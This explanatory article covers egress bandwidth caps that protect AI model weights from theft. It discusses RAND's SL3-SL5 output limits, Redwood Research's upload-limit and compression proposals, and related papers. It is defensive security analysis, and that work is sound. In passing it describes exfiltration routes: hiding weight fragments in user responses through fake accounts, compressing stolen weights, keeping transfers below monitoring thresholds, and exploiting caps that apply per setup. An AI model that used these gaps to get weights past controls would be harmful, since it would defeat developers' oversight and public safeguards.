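# Egress bandwidth limits in AI developers' security commitments and in graded security levels

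## What an egress limit does and how security levels are graded

An egress bandwidth limit caps the amount of data that can leave a set of computers. The term comes from networking, where egress means outbound traffic. In AI security, the limit applies to the computers that hold a model's weights, and it is meant for cases where an intruder has already got past the other defenses and wants to copy the weights out.

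The American research nonprofit RAND included egress bandwidth limits in the security levels of its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted egress controls in May 2025. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) uses a physical cap on outbound data as its backstop against weight theft.

### Why thieves want weights, and why size gets in their way

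Model weights are the numerical parameters, arranged in very large matrices, that a model acquires in training. Together with the architecture (the plan of how the computations fit together), they make up the model. RAND concentrated on weights because they embody the computing power, data and research that make AI development expensive. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, but RAND considers that harder to keep secret than the weights, and it might be possible to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

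Theft also takes the model out of the developer's control. A developer that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests, log them, close accounts and withdraw the model. These controls run on the developer's machines and do not apply to a stolen copy, which the developer cannot recall. Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, such as training to decline dangerous requests. But a thief can remove that training, as Thiergart (2025, *Security*) pointed out in a talk on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that works on the highest of RAND's levels.

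Model weights are hard to steal because the file is so large. In 2024, RAND put the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, in the terabytes and expected them to grow. Commenters on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a LessWrong forum post, more recently guessed 1 to 10 TB, and one cited a mention of "multi-terabyte model weights" in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

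The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the rate at which it can be transferred out. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so transferring it takes 800 seconds (about 13 minutes) over a 10 Gbit/s connection and 8 million seconds (about 93 days) over a connection limited to 1 Mbit/s.

An egress limit protects little besides weights, because few other secrets are as large. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* contrasts weights with source code and dissidents' emails, which are small enough to get through almost any connection. A one-megabyte document crosses the 1 Mbit/s link in eight seconds. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that the research ideas behind a model also have no natural "size defense" and that some of the most valuable could leak in an overheard phone call.

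The argument for egress limits, even for weights, depends on the model being much larger than the volume of data that has to leave for legitimate reasons. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes that it is and calls for other controls where it is not. RAND adds that rate limits may become untenable if much smaller models acquire capabilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The relevant model size is the least data that would still give a thief a useful copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues from experiments on small open models that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards can compress weights far below their size in memory, which proportionally shortens the time needed to steal them.

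### Four measures that share a name

Writers use "egress limiting" loosely. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), for example, applies the term to rate limits, content quotas and enforced formats for outgoing messages. A developer could truthfully claim to limit egress by using any of several controls, but their effectiveness differs greatly once an intruder fully controls the servers that hold the weights.

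A rate cap limits how many bits can leave per second, which determines how long an intruder needs to take everything. If the cap is a setting in the server's own software, the intruder can change it. Compromised software cannot alter a narrow cable or a separate network device, so both RAND (from its fourth level up) and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* specify hardware. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalog of safety measures for general-purpose AI, notes that rate limiting works only if it covers every output connection of every place that stores the weights. Ten links at 1 Mbit/s each would cut the 93 days to nine.

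A cap on total volume limits how many bytes may leave a data center over a given period. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing model-generated text, explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, no attack can have stolen more than 10 GB. Redwood Research raises the possibility of a cap so low that an intruder could not get the model's weights out even with complete control of the servers that answer users' requests, but leaves open whether such a cap is workable.

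A rate limit caps the speed of a transfer, while a volume limit caps the total data sent over a set period. A link that runs at 1 Mbit/s all year carries about 3.9 TB, enough for almost four copies of a one-terabyte model. A 10 Gbit/s link with a 10 GB allowance would use it up in eight seconds and then have to close. A volume cap therefore needs a counter that an intruder cannot reset and a switch that an intruder cannot hold open, so both must sit outside the compromised machines. The count must also cover all connections and users together (an aggregate output limit), because a per-account quota does little to stop someone who can open more accounts.

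Deny-by-default egress blocks every outbound connection that the developer has not expressly approved, so an intruder cannot send the model's weights straight to their own server. It does not limit how much data goes to approved destinations. A firewall outside the compromised servers will keep enforcing the rule, but a public model must be able to send answers to its users, so that route stays open. Brown and colleagues assume an intruder who uses this route by registering fake customer accounts and hiding pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking responses.

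Monitoring looks for unusual traffic. RAND's list of warning signs includes jumps in throughput, unusually long connections and large amounts of output that no human could read. Monitoring does not block anything by itself, and intruders know how to stay below its thresholds. APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, split its stolen archives into chunks smaller than 1 MB, according to MITRE's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017), an entry in a public catalog of attack techniques. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* argues that detection also doesn't help if the whole model can leave in one operation, because the weights are gone before anyone can respond.

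The rate cap and monitoring belong together because a slower theft gives the defender more days to notice it. Brown and colleagues model a theft with a fixed chance *p* of detection on each day, so that a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 percent, the 93-day theft succeeds about 39 times in 100. If *p* is 5 percent, it succeeds less than once in 100. The 13-minute theft nearly always succeeds in both cases. These values of *p* are only illustrations, and the formula assumes that the chance of detection is the same every day and that the thief gains nothing from part of the file. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also calls for monitoring and for accounting of the bandwidth used, but it keeps the physical cap separate, as the one control that should hold if detection fails.

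Some thefts bypass all four measures. An insider may carry out a disk. A competitor may use distillation, which means training an imitation on the answers that the original model gives to paying customers, and that traffic looks legitimate. The specialists whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some thought they were extremely useful with little effect on normal use, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

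### Levels of security and classes of attacker

RAND's scale grades a system's security by the attacks the system can stop. It sorts attacks into five operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5) according to the people, time and money behind them. It then defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each as the security needed to stop attacks in the category with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both sets of definitions in 2026, and the table condenses them.

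| Attacker class | Who, roughly | Resources for one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs and hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money and skill but real access | SL3 |
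| OC4 | Standard operations of leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure built over decades | SL5 |

The budget grows a million-fold from the lowest level to the highest. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks in its class, while SL5 requires only that someone "could plausibly" claim this of the system. In 2024, RAND thought that no one could yet achieve SL5.

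RAND's researchers listed 38 ways of attacking a developer and asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each class of attacker. The researchers generally assigned each security measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it guards against. The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3. Output limits first appear at SL3, the first level to address insiders, and SL4 requires hardware limits on all continuous outbound connections.

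The levels also require dozens of other measures, from background checks to guards, and RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. An egress limit alone therefore does not qualify a developer for any level. The scale also has no official examiner. Thiergart said in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, but this was explicitly a personal estimate, because companies did not state their level publicly.

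Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rename RAND's 2024 security levels "weight security levels" (WSL1 to WSL5) to distinguish them from a parallel scale for research ideas. WSL4 is the same as RAND's SL4.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL) are a separate scale from RAND's, so a developer that applies ASL-3 has not thereby claimed to meet SL3. Once a model can do something that Anthropic regards as sufficiently dangerous, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for a matching set of safeguards, and weight security is only one part of that set. RAND's scale has no such trigger, and RAND stresses that its levels do not by themselves imply how much security any model needs. The two approaches can be used together, since a company's policy may specify which attackers its safeguards should withstand, and RAND offered its levels as a rough blueprint for such policies.

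### Recommendations, commitments, statements and duties

Egress limits turn up in four kinds of document, and the same sentence would carry a different weight in each.

Recommendations are not binding. RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and intends them to inform security teams' decisions. The SL5 draft's statement that "Organizations prevent exfiltration of covered models through physical bandwidth limitation" is a proposal until an organization adopts it or a contract or regulator refers to it, though its wording could be mistaken for a report of existing practice or a rule in force. Recommendations can still be the most exact of the four, because their writers reveal nothing about a real system and take on no liability when they name a figure.

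A company commitment is a promise about the company's own conduct, often to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain capability. The company chooses the wording and can revise it later. An outsider can detect a breach only if the wording is specific enough. For example, a developer would clearly break a promise to cap outbound data at a stated volume per month by exceeding that volume, but it would be hard to establish that it had broken a promise of "strong egress controls".

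A statement that a control is in place is a factual claim that is either true or false when it is made. For example, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports in a caption that Anthropic uses egress limiting as a form of strong guarantee against exfiltration. The caption cites Anthropic, so the evidence is only the company's own account. A statement like this also leaves unclear which of the four measures the company means, how tight the limit is and which connections it covers.

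A legal duty applies whether or not the developer agrees to it, and a public authority can investigate and penalize a failure to comply. This makes it the most binding of the four, though its requirements may not be the strictest. A law may require adequate protection for weights without specifying the method, so a developer could comply without capping egress. A law may also require developers to follow the security policies they publish, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable as the company worded it.

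## RAND's 2024 report: output limits at Security Levels 3, 4 and 5

Appendix B of RAND's May 2024 report lists the measures RAND expects at each security level, including numerical output limits. Sella Nevo, the lead author, counted 167 recommended measures in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. Only a few of them concern output limits, but a developer could copy their figures directly into a commitment to limit egress. The figures are given as a share of the weights per year, kilobytes per hour or gigabytes per month. They are not all consistent, and RAND offers most of them only as examples.

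It is unclear whether RAND had the idea of output limits before its 2024 report. RAND published an interim report in 2023, and VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* described that report's list of about 40 ways to attack a developer. In February 2024, before the final report came out, *Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising* (Greenblatt, 2024) cited earlier RAND work on defending weights but called the large size of weight files an "under-discussed" point. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the interim report omitted output limits or gave them little attention.

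### Security Level 3: three ways to work with the weights

The output limit at SL3 follows from a rule that nobody, including authorized staff, may read the weights directly. Anyone who can read a file can copy it. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of a company that gives 50 employees full access and is 98 percent sure that each of them would not steal the weights. The chance that nobody steals them is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so a theft is more likely than not.

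RAND therefore wants staff to access the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult. It describes three acceptable kinds, called alternatives A, B and C. Security teams may reject any of them as too weak or add others.

Alternative A is a fixed set of functions that the security team has reviewed. Customers' requests go through a function that accepts text and returns only the model's output tokens, or the scores it gives to possible tokens. Researchers who want to adjust the model get one function that runs inputs forward through it and another that carries error signals back. The review has to look for functions that could leak the weights gradually, as well as code that copies them outright. For example, a thief could collect all the weights by repeatedly calling a seemingly harmless function that returns one at a time.

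Alternative B lets authorized users run any code on the weights, inside a secure environment that limits the total output. RAND suggests a limit of less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. In its example, researchers upload code and data to the server through an input-only connection, and results leave through a separate connection that carries at most 400 KB an hour. A good deal of research needs little output. For example, a researcher can upload a large program that examines billions of weights on the server and returns a short table of results.

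Alternative C is an isolated network. Engineers can run any code and produce unlimited output, but the computers have no outside connections, and guards or other controls keep electronic devices from entering or leaving the room. The approach relies on people being unable to carry much information out in their heads or on paper. RAND considers it promising for the most flexible work, though it costs more, is harder to scale, and may become harder to enforce as digital technology carried by people becomes harder to detect.

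Only Alternative B has a volume cap. A developer could meet this part of SL3 with reviewed functions and an isolated room, without capping total outgoing data. Readers therefore cannot tell from a claim to have reached SL3 whether the developer limits egress.

RAND recommends a separate SL3 limit on how fast each customer can use the model. It estimates that a thief restricted to 100 tokens per second would probably need months to extract all the weights. That estimate is very cautious for plain text. At roughly four bytes per token, 100 tokens per second is 400 bytes per second, so extracting one terabyte would take about 79 years. But the limit applies to each set of login credentials, so a thief with 1,000 accounts could extract a terabyte in about a month. SL3 relies on monitoring that adds up suspicious behavior across all users to counter fake accounts, not on a cap.

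Meeting SL3 would also disrupt existing work. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) gives full access to the weights, and so fails all three alternatives.

### Checking the SL3 examples against each other

RAND gives several example figures for Alternative B and says that some frontier models were already 1 TB or larger. The table applies each figure to a 1 TB model.

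| Example | Output per year | Share of a 1 TB model | Time to release 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the weights per year | 10 GB | 1% | 100 years |
| 400 KB per hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 285 years |
| About 100 bits per second | 0.4 GB | 0.04% | 2,500 years |
| 1 GB per month for one researcher | 12 GB | 1.2% | 83 years |
| 1 GB per month for each of 50 accounts | 600 GB | 60% | 20 months |

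The limit of 400 KB per hour stays well within 1 percent. But RAND then says that researchers working under it can read no more than "about 100 bits per second". The hourly limit works out to 889 bits, or 111 bytes, per second, so RAND probably wrote "bits" for "bytes". RAND's PDF edition has the same two figures as the e-book, so the mistake did not come from converting the report to an e-book. It does little harm if a developer copies the hourly figure, but a developer that copied the figure in bits would give its researchers about a ninth of the intended capacity.

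The monthly quota is harder to reconcile with the other limits. A single researcher who used all of it would take out 12 GB a year, more than the 10 GB that the 1 percent limit allows. RAND also calls for a hard limit on the number of accounts with a quota, for example 50. Fifty accounts could release 600 GB a year, or 60 times the 1 percent limit, and an intruder who took over all of them could extract the whole model in 20 months. Elsewhere in SL3, RAND allows up to 100 people this kind of access, which would cut the time to 10 months. The quota also conflicts with the hourly limit, because sending 1 GB at 400 KB an hour would take 104 days.

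The numbers agree if the 1 percent applies to each researcher separately, since 12 GB a year is exactly 1 percent of a 1.2 TB model, but this conflicts with the wording, which limits the "total (aggregate) output rate". They also agree if the 1 GB quota is a maximum for any one person, under a much lower limit for everyone together. In that case, 50 researchers would share 10 GB a year, or about 17 MB each per month. RAND does not say which reading it intends, and the two differ by a factor of about 60. A company that promised to follow RAND's SL3 output limits without giving further details could mean either one.

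### Security Level 4: a hardware cap on everything that leaves

At SL4, the weights must stay in what RAND calls a protected setup, which is physically separate from the outside world and has only defined and managed connections. The setup can be as small as one server or as large as a data center. RAND suspects that standard cloud services could not meet the requirements, but a more customized service might.

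RAND suggests setting the hardware limit on continuous outgoing communication at no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, totaled across all connections. For a 1 TB model, this is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 kB (12.7 kilobits) per second, which is slower than a 14.4 kbit/s dial-up modem from the early 1990s.

RAND mentions cables with limited bandwidth as a way to enforce the cap, but ordinary network equipment is much too fast. Even early Ethernet, at 10 Mbit/s, could carry almost 800 times the cap. An old-fashioned serial link at 9,600 bits per second would work, since it can carry at most about 38 GB a year. Otherwise, the developer would need a dedicated device that throttles or counts the traffic.

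The 5 percent cap at SL4 is stricter than the 1 percent cap at SL3 because it covers all outgoing traffic. The SL3 cap applies only to the output of code that researchers run under Alternative B, and excludes answers to customers and the output of reviewed functions. If a developer has a 1 TB model, its researchers take out 10 GB a year, and its customers receive 1 TB of answers a year, it stays within the SL3 cap but exceeds the SL4 cap about 20 times over. Because the levels are cumulative, the SL3 cap still applies at SL4. If the researchers use their full 10 GB, only 40 GB a year remains for all other traffic, including answers to customers.

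RAND does not require developers to enforce the SL3 cap in hardware, so they could do it in software. At SL4, RAND says security should not depend on software or general-purpose hardware. It calls for all outside connections to go through specialized chips that cannot run arbitrary code and that support only a simple set of requests to the model. It also calls for developers to remove or disable Wi-Fi modules, speakers, cameras and USB ports, which could otherwise be used to bypass the capped connections.

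RAND allows several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights, but does not make clear whether the 5 percent cap applies to each setup or to all of them together. If each of 20 data centers has its own 5 percent allowance, an intruder in all 20 could take a different twentieth of the weights from each and assemble a complete copy within a year. If each setup is a single server and the developer has 1,000 of them, the combined allowance is 50 complete copies a year, or about one a week. Since the copies are identical, a cap on each setup limits theft only if the intruder can't get into many of them. To avoid this, a commitment would have to state the total for the whole organization.

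The cap also covers only "continuous" communication. Without some such exception, a developer limited to 50 GB a year would need 20 years to send its own 1 TB model to a new data center. Under a separate RAND rule for SL3, several people must approve each full copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, and the developer must monitor and record it. An intruder who could forge that approval could copy the whole model without having to defeat the cap.

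### Testing whether the weights can get out

At SL4, RAND recommends that developers try to steal their own weights in two ways. In the automated version, software inside the protected setup continually tries to copy itself and contact an address on the internet, so it can reveal a gap that opens after someone changes the configuration. Some security specialists call this blue-dye testing. In the manual version, a team starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for creative ways to get information out, so that the developer can block them.

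Both tests begin inside the defenses, where an egress limit has to work, but they are better at finding unknown routes than at checking known ones. If a test program fails to reach the internet, that shows a particular route is closed, but the approved connections could still exceed 5 percent a year in total. To check the total, testers would have to send as much data as possible through every approved connection at once and measure what arrives. RAND does not describe such a measurement.

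RAND's 2024 report asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It says each layer should hold even if an attacker has completely defeated the others. Reviewers should test each layer separately and treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. A developer that counted its output cap as a layer would therefore have to show that the cap still works when an intruder controls every machine behind it.

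None of this requires the developer to publish the results. RAND recommends that an SL4 organization treat significant details of its weight security as sensitive. It wants policymakers and other outsiders to understand how a company's measures translate into security, but it accepts that companies cannot responsibly share everything. A developer could cite this advice to justify keeping the size of its cap secret, and outsiders would then have no figure to check.

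### How much of the model a thief needs

A volume cap works because a thief cannot take more data than leaves the system. But a thief may not need all of the data, as Nevo pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris while discussing attempts to work out a model's weights from its answers.

The first of RAND's two reasons is that weights can be stored at lower precision. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but models still perform decently with 4-bit weights. A model with 500 billion weights takes up 1 TB at 16 bits and 250 GB at 4 bits, so a thief could copy a quarter of the data and still have a working model.

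The second reason is that many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides part of the model into sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. RAND thinks a portion of such a model, for example 25 percent of the weights, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Taking that portion at 4-bit precision would reduce 1 TB to 62.5 GB. In the interview, Nevo gave a more extreme example of a thief who takes one of eight experts at 4-bit precision, which is one thirty-second of the original, or 31 GB. He described the experts as independent models, which is a simplification, and it is uncertain how well one would work without the rest. He also expected that a thief with a narrow purpose might need even less.

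RAND advises developers to assume that the "effective" size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory, and preferably less, because researchers will probably discover further shortcuts. The table shows how this assumption changes the caps for a 1 TB model. The last column shows how long a thief would need if the developer ignored the advice and set the SL4 cap at 50 GB a year.

| Amount the thief needs | 1 percent per year | 5 percent per year | Time to take it at 50 GB per year |
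|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB (size in memory) | 10 GB (2.5 kbit/s) | 50 GB (12.7 kbit/s) | 20 years |
| 100 GB (ten times smaller) | 1 GB (250 bit/s) | 5 GB (1.3 kbit/s) | 2 years |
| 31 GB (one expert of eight, at 4 bits) | 0.3 GB (80 bit/s) | 1.6 GB (400 bit/s) | 7.5 months |

With the minimum discount, the example of 400 KB an hour no longer fits, because 3.5 GB a year is 3.5 percent of 100 GB. The quota example is much further from fitting, because fifty accounts with 1 GB a month each could together release a useful copy every two months.

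RAND gives the advice on effective size under SL3 but does not repeat it under SL4. The advice should also apply to SL4, since SL4 includes the SL3 measures and a thief can use the same shortcuts. But a developer could read "5 percent of the size of the weights" literally, set the cap at 50 GB, and claim to follow the recommendation even though a thief could steal a useful copy in two years.

A two-year delay may protect a company's lead reasonably well but protect the public from misuse rather poorly. RAND argues that a very slow theft is less feasible and less useful. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that newer models reduce the value of a stolen one in a competition between countries, although the theft could still give the attacker years of advantage. Newer models do not help if the worry is misuse, because a stolen model that can do something terrible can still do it after the company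 has released a better one.

The amount of data that a percentage limit allows also depends on which copy of the weights the developer measures. 500 billion weights take up 2 TB at 32 bits each and 250 GB at 4 bits each, so a 1 percent limit could allow anywhere from 2.5 GB to 20 GB. A limit in gigabytes per year avoids this problem if the developer also states the effective size it assumed.

The caps may be stricter than necessary. RAND doubts that 1 percent of the weights would be really useful to a thief, though it warns that this could change as research advances. But under an annual cap, stolen fragments can add up over the years. An intruder who remained undetected for five years under a 5 percent cap would have a quarter of the size the developer used to set the cap.

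### Security Level 5: physical media or a sealed device

SL5 requires every copy of the weights to be in one of two kinds of isolated storage. The first is a completely isolated network, which RAND expects developers to use for training and for research that needs direct access to the weights. Data should leave this network only rarely, and several people must review and approve each transfer. The data must be encrypted and travel on an easily destroyed storage device that holds at most one hundredth of the weights, or 10 GB for a 1 TB model. RAND suggests optical discs, and an ordinary DVD, which holds 4.7 GB, would be within that 10 GB limit.

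RAND also sets an SL5 limit of 50 GB per month across all forms of communication. Unlike the SL3 and SL4 caps, this limit does not depend on the size of the model, so it is stricter than the SL4 cap only for models larger than 12 TB. For a 1 TB model, it allows 600 GB a year, or 60 percent of the model, compared with 5 percent a year at SL4. If the model's effective size is a tenth of its full size, 50 GB a month would be enough to remove a useful copy in two months.

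The isolated network is still much harder to steal from than an SL4 setup, mainly because of the isolation and the review rather than the volume cap. An intruder cannot send anything out over the internet and has to get about ten DVDs a month past several reviewers. Security then depends on whether the reviewers would notice weights disguised as research results, and a hardware cap makes that kind of human judgment unnecessary. A developer that wanted to follow SL4's approach could keep the review and also scale the monthly limit to the effective size of the model.

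RAND makes one exception to the 50 GB limit, for weights that leave inside a specialized hardware security module. Hardware security modules are tamper-resistant devices that normally hold cryptographic keys and use them without releasing them. The version for AI would hold the weights, answer requests and allow limited fine-tuning, but have no function for outputting the weights. RAND expects all models in production to run on such devices.

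The devices would sit inside a protected setup that meets the SL4 requirements, so the hardware cap of about 5 percent a year would still apply to the setup's connections. RAND adds the condition that the hardware must restrict the fine-tuning function so tightly that nobody could extract the weights with the number of requests the device would normally handle in its lifetime. In effect, the developer would have to work out how much each request reveals about the weights and add it up over years, which is harder than counting bytes. The outside connections would also add noise and delays to stop an intruder from sending signals through, for example, the timing of responses.

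RAND considers this approach far more robust than the others it describes. The approach is modeled on how organizations protect the master keys behind secure websites. Like model weights, those keys have to stay secret while supporting a service at large scale, but they are tiny, whereas a large model might need many devices that exchange data quickly. In 2024, RAND knew of no implementation and listed several unsolved problems, including how to copy weights between devices and how to prevent a thief from reconstructing them from the results of fine-tuning. Some details of the specification are also unreliable. For example, it requires the device's casing to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, but this US government standard for cryptographic hardware has only four levels.

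### Where the caps stop working

RAND treats its figures as provisional. It calls for more research on where to set the SL4 threshold and expects to correct the benchmarks over time. The experts it consulted disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The figures are best used as a starting point for a developer's own calculation, especially since RAND did not write them as a compliance standard.

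The calculation gives unworkably low limits for small models. If a model with dangerous capabilities took up only 10 GB, a cap of 5 percent a year would allow 500 MB, or about 127 bits per second for all users together. After a tenfold discount for effective size, this falls to about 13 bits per second, less than two characters of text per second. RAND expects rate limits to become untenable in this situation. The problem also matters for a developer that keeps several models in the same protected setup, since the cap has to suit the smallest one it wants to protect.

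Research ideas are smaller still. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These can be extremely valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, among language models from 2012 to 2023, improved algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Yet a few lines of code can convey an insight. Ten lines might take up 500 bytes and pass in about three seconds through a link limited to 1.3 kbit/s, the SL4 cap for a 1 TB model after the tenfold discount. A volume cap low enough to stop such a leak would also prevent useful work.

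Many insights would bypass the link entirely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain them, and a glimpse of someone's screen may be enough. The experts they consulted considered human intelligence threats highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalization, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people and computers have the complete picture. At the two highest of their five insight security levels, this could involve isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel, communication and remote work.

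Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a developer to secure its model weights at an appropriate level before adding measures to protect its insights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create them. The two levels can differ. For example, a developer that thought attackers were more likely to go after its weights could choose level 4 for the weights, with the hardware cap on output, and level 2 for its insights.

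## Can a model serve users under such a cap?

A cap on outgoing data has to be low compared with the size of the weights, but it also limits the answers sent to customers, which leave through the same connections a thief would use. For a 1 TB model, RAND's SL4 cap would be 50 GB a year, or about 400 tokens (300 words) a second across all users, at about 4 bytes per token. If the developer bases the cap on an effective size ten times smaller, the limit falls to 40 tokens a second.

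At 500 tokens per answer, the larger cap allows about 68,000 answers a day and the smaller one about 6,800. That might be enough for a company's own researchers or a few vetted customers, but not for a public chatbot. A physical speed limit makes the problem worse, because capacity left unused at night cannot be used during busy hours.

Commercial services operate at a much larger scale. In October 2025, Google said its AI products were processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, according to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*. That is about 500 million tokens a second, more than a million times what the 50 GB cap allows. Google's figure is not directly comparable with the cap, because it covers many products and presumably includes text that the models only read. The Decoder also argues that it reflects computing effort more than real usage. But even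 if only one token in 1,000 belonged to an answer from the model Google most wanted to protect, that model would need to send about 500,000 tokens a second, over 1,000 times the cap for a 1 TB model and over 100 times the cap for a 10 TB model.

### Lifetime output compared with model size

Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 proposal for Redwood Research starts from a looser limit than RAND's. He compared the size of a model's weights with the total data its servers would send out over its commercial life. If that total is smaller than the weights, a developer can let every answer through and still stop an intruder from taking a full copy.

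Greenblatt estimated the ratio of a model's lifetime output to the size of its weights from how developers divide their computing budgets. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe the best balance between model size and training data, a developer trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Greenblatt expected a developer's most powerful model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps far fewer, because a developer that expected more use would do better to put more of its budget into training a better model. Most of the tokens processed in use come from prompts, which do not need to be sent back. He concluded that lifetime output would probably exceed the size of the weights by no more than a few orders of magnitude, and that the number of generated tokens might be close to the number of parameters.

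A 1 TB model with 500 billion parameters shows how wide this range is. If it generates one token per parameter, its answers total 2 TB of plain text, or twice the size of the weights. Under the Chinchilla ratio, it would train on 10 trillion tokens. If it generated 100 times as many tokens as it trained on, its answers would total 4,000 times the size of the weights.

Greenblatt later added to the post a real figure from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. Greenblatt assumed that a tenth of them came from GPT-4, which works out to about 150,000 tokens a second, or 19 TB of plain text a year. He also assumed that GPT-4's weights took up about 1 TB when compressed, so a year's output would be about 20 times the size of the weights. That ratio fits his estimate, but 19 TB is nearly 400 times the 50 GB that RAND's cap would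 allow. Greenblatt could therefore be right about the ratio even if RAND's cap is far too low for GPT-4's actual traffic.

The estimate is weakest for cheaper models. Developers train some models on far more data per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio, because a smaller model with more training costs less to run. Greenblatt gave GPT-3.5 Turbo as a probable example and expected upload limits to be less effective or more costly for such models. A commenter pointed out that an analysis by Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, had reached a similar conclusion about how developers should divide computing power between training and use. Greenblatt replied that his argument also assumed that developers would value capability enough to stay near the Chinchilla ratio, and that his estimate might therefore be off by an order of magnitude. He thought developers could make a much better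 forecast from their private data.

### Compressing answers with a weaker model

Greenblatt's main way of closing the gap is to compress the answers. The developer divides its system into an inner data center, which holds the strong model's weights, and an outer one, which communicates with users. Both contain a copy of a second, weaker model. The outer data center passes each request inward with an ID number and a seed for any random choices. The strong model writes the answer, and the inner data center compresses it using the weak model's predictions. Only the compressed answer and the ID leave through the capped connection. The outer data center then restores the text with its copy of the weak model and sends it to the user.

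The compression method, arithmetic coding, uses fewer bits for tokens that the weak model rates as more likely. A token to which the weak model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of 93 percent takes about 0.1 bits, one with a probability of 50 percent takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits. The developer can reduce the number of bits by training the weak model to imitate the strong one. It can also train the strong model to write shorter answers that the weak one can predict more easily.

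One commenter asked why the scheme needed a second AI model when ordinary compression software was available. Greenblatt answered that a model compresses text much further. But a copy of the second model has to sit where data can leave freely, so the developer must be willing to risk its theft. He suggested an open model, or GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 if the developer wanted to protect GPT-5. A stronger second model predicts the answers better but also does more harm if stolen.

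Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits per token was plausible but optimistic. In an experiment for Redwood Research, Fabien Roger trained a large model from the open Pythia family on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, and trained a smaller Pythia model to imitate it. The smaller model could compress the larger one's answers to less than 1 bit per token. Compression improved as both models grew, but the post reporting the experiment described 0.1 bits as unlikely without further measures. The answers were also easier to compress than those of a normal chat service, because the large model always chose its most likely token.

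Two years later, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tested compression on logs of real chatbot conversations. Rinberg, its lead author, presents the work as a continuation of Greenblatt's proposal. The researchers used Mistral-7B, a small open model, with add-ons trained on ten topics. The right add-on halved the size of the compressed text compared with Mistral-7B alone. In practice, software has to choose the add-on, and when it could see only the user's prompt, it chose correctly 55 percent of the time. Even the wrong add-on usually helped, so the text still came to about 1.4 bits per token, 14 times Greenblatt's optimistic figure. A developer might do better by training the helper on its own model's answers, since these add-ons did not imitate any particular strong model.

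The table shows how many tokens per second each level of compression would allow a 1 TB model to send.

| Form of the answers | Bits per token | Cap of 50 GB per year | Cap of 5 GB per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 32 | 400 | 40 |
| Compressed, tested on chat logs | 1.4 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Compressed, tested on Pythia models | under 1 | over 12,700 | over 1,270 |
| Greenblatt's optimistic figure | 0.1 | 127,000 | 12,700 |

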